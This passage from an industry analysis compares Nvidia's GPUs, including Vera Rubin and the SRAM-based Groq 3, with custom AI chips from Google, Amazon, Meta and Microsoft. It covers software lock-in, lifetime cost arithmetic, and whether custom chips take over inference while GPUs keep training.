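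Outside customers are harder to move off Nvidia. Few of them run one model on thousands of chips, and many can't hire the right engineers. Third Bridge's expert considers software Google's biggest challenge with the TPU, because most developers use PyTorch and CUDA, and expertise in Google's own tools, XLA and JAX, is mostly inside Google. Google's newer PyTorch support addresses part of this problem, but it doesn't make up for customers' lack of experience with TPUs.

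Nvidia may also gain more influence over the software that developers share. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models and maintains widely used software for running them. If the purchase goes through, makers of other chips will depend on Nvidia, a competitor, to keep this software working well on their hardware.

### Vera Rubin and the chips from Groq

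Nvidia has responded most directly to custom chips by releasing faster hardware. It has shipped Vera Rubin to Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle and others. AWS began renting it to customers on December 1, the same day it announced Trainium3SR. Garman says the system is 2.5 times as fast as the GB300 at inference and nearly twice as fast at training.

Nvidia also lacked a chip for services that need extremely fast answers. In December 2025, it made a deal, reportedly worth $20 billion, with Groq, a startup whose chips use SRAM. Air Street Press calls the deal an acquisition, but formally Nvidia licensed Groq's technology non-exclusively and hired its founder and other employees.

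In March 2026, Nvidia announced the Groq 3, an inference chip with about 500 MB of SRAM and no HBM. A rack holds 256 chips, with about 128 GB of SRAM in total. Storing the weights of a model as large as Amazon's Ergo at 4 bits each would take about 1,100 chips, or more than four racks.

Groq 3 works alongside Vera Rubin's GPUs, which handle prefill, keep the KV caches in their HBM and do the attention calculations during decode. The Groq chips hold the weights of the feed-forward layers. This split keeps the caches out of the Groq chips' scarce SRAM, but data has to move back and forth between the two kinds of chip at each layer for every token.

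Nvidia's Groq 3 uses SRAM instead of HBM, and Samsung makes it rather than TSMC. Nvidia can therefore sell more inference hardware while HBM and TSMC's capacity are scarce. Amazon announced its own SRAM chip nine months after Nvidia did. Meta has no SRAM chip on its public roadmap and says Arke and Astrid aren't meant for the fastest services, so it may have to buy SRAM chips from another company.

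### Do GPUs cost less over their lifetime?

In its November results, Nvidia called Vera Rubin the "most versatile" computing platform ever built. Versatility is central to its argument about cost. A GPU can train models while it is new, run them later and eventually do less demanding jobs, and Nvidia keeps improving the software for older chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, argued in November 2025 that this long life gives GPUs a cost advantage over other accelerators. She said customers were still fully using A100s shipped six years earlier.

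The argument is sound, but a higher price can cancel out a longer life. If a $30,000 GPU lasts six years, it costs $5,000 a year. A $20,000 custom chip that does the same work costs no more per year as long as it lasts at least

6 years × $20,000 ÷ $30,000 = 4 years.

Nvidia would have an advantage if new kinds of models made the custom chip useless after three years. If both chips lasted six years, the custom chip would cost a third less than Nvidia's.

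A chip's later years are also worth less than its earlier ones. When electricity is scarce, an operator may remove a working chip because a newer one produces several times as many tokens with the same power. The A100's popularity in research papers supports Kress's claim that old GPUs remain useful, but a university may keep an old GPU that a hyperscaler would replace to free up power.

### Do custom chips take inference while GPUs keep training?

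Google's TPUs are the clearest counterexample to the common view that custom chips will take over inference while GPUs keep training. Google trains Gemini on TPUs and sells the TPU 8t mainly for training, and Anthropic also uses TPUs mostly for training.

Trainium is a weaker counterexample. AWS built it for training, but it succeeded at inference first. Anthropic's known training work on it is generating answers for reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. Anthropic gets most of its computing from Amazon and Google, but both also rent out Nvidia GPUs, so this alone doesn't show how much of its training runs on custom chips.

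The view fits Meta and Microsoft better. Microsoft designed the Maia 200 for inference, and Meta canceled the training chip that might have replaced some of its GPUs. Meta does train recommendation models on the MTIA 300, though.

Companies also use GPUs for inference. Meta serves its generative models largely on GPUs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI, which has one of the largest inference workloads in the world, mostly uses Nvidia chips. Nvidia spent a reported $20 billion on Groq's technology, which suggests that it does not expect to lose the inference market.

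Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* instead separates predictable, high-volume work from work that needs flexibility. This distinction fits the evidence better. Google knows far in advance how it will train Gemini, and it controls the model, the software and the chip. A researcher testing a new design, or a cloud customer whose plans AWS can't foresee, is more likely to need a GPU, whether for training or inference.
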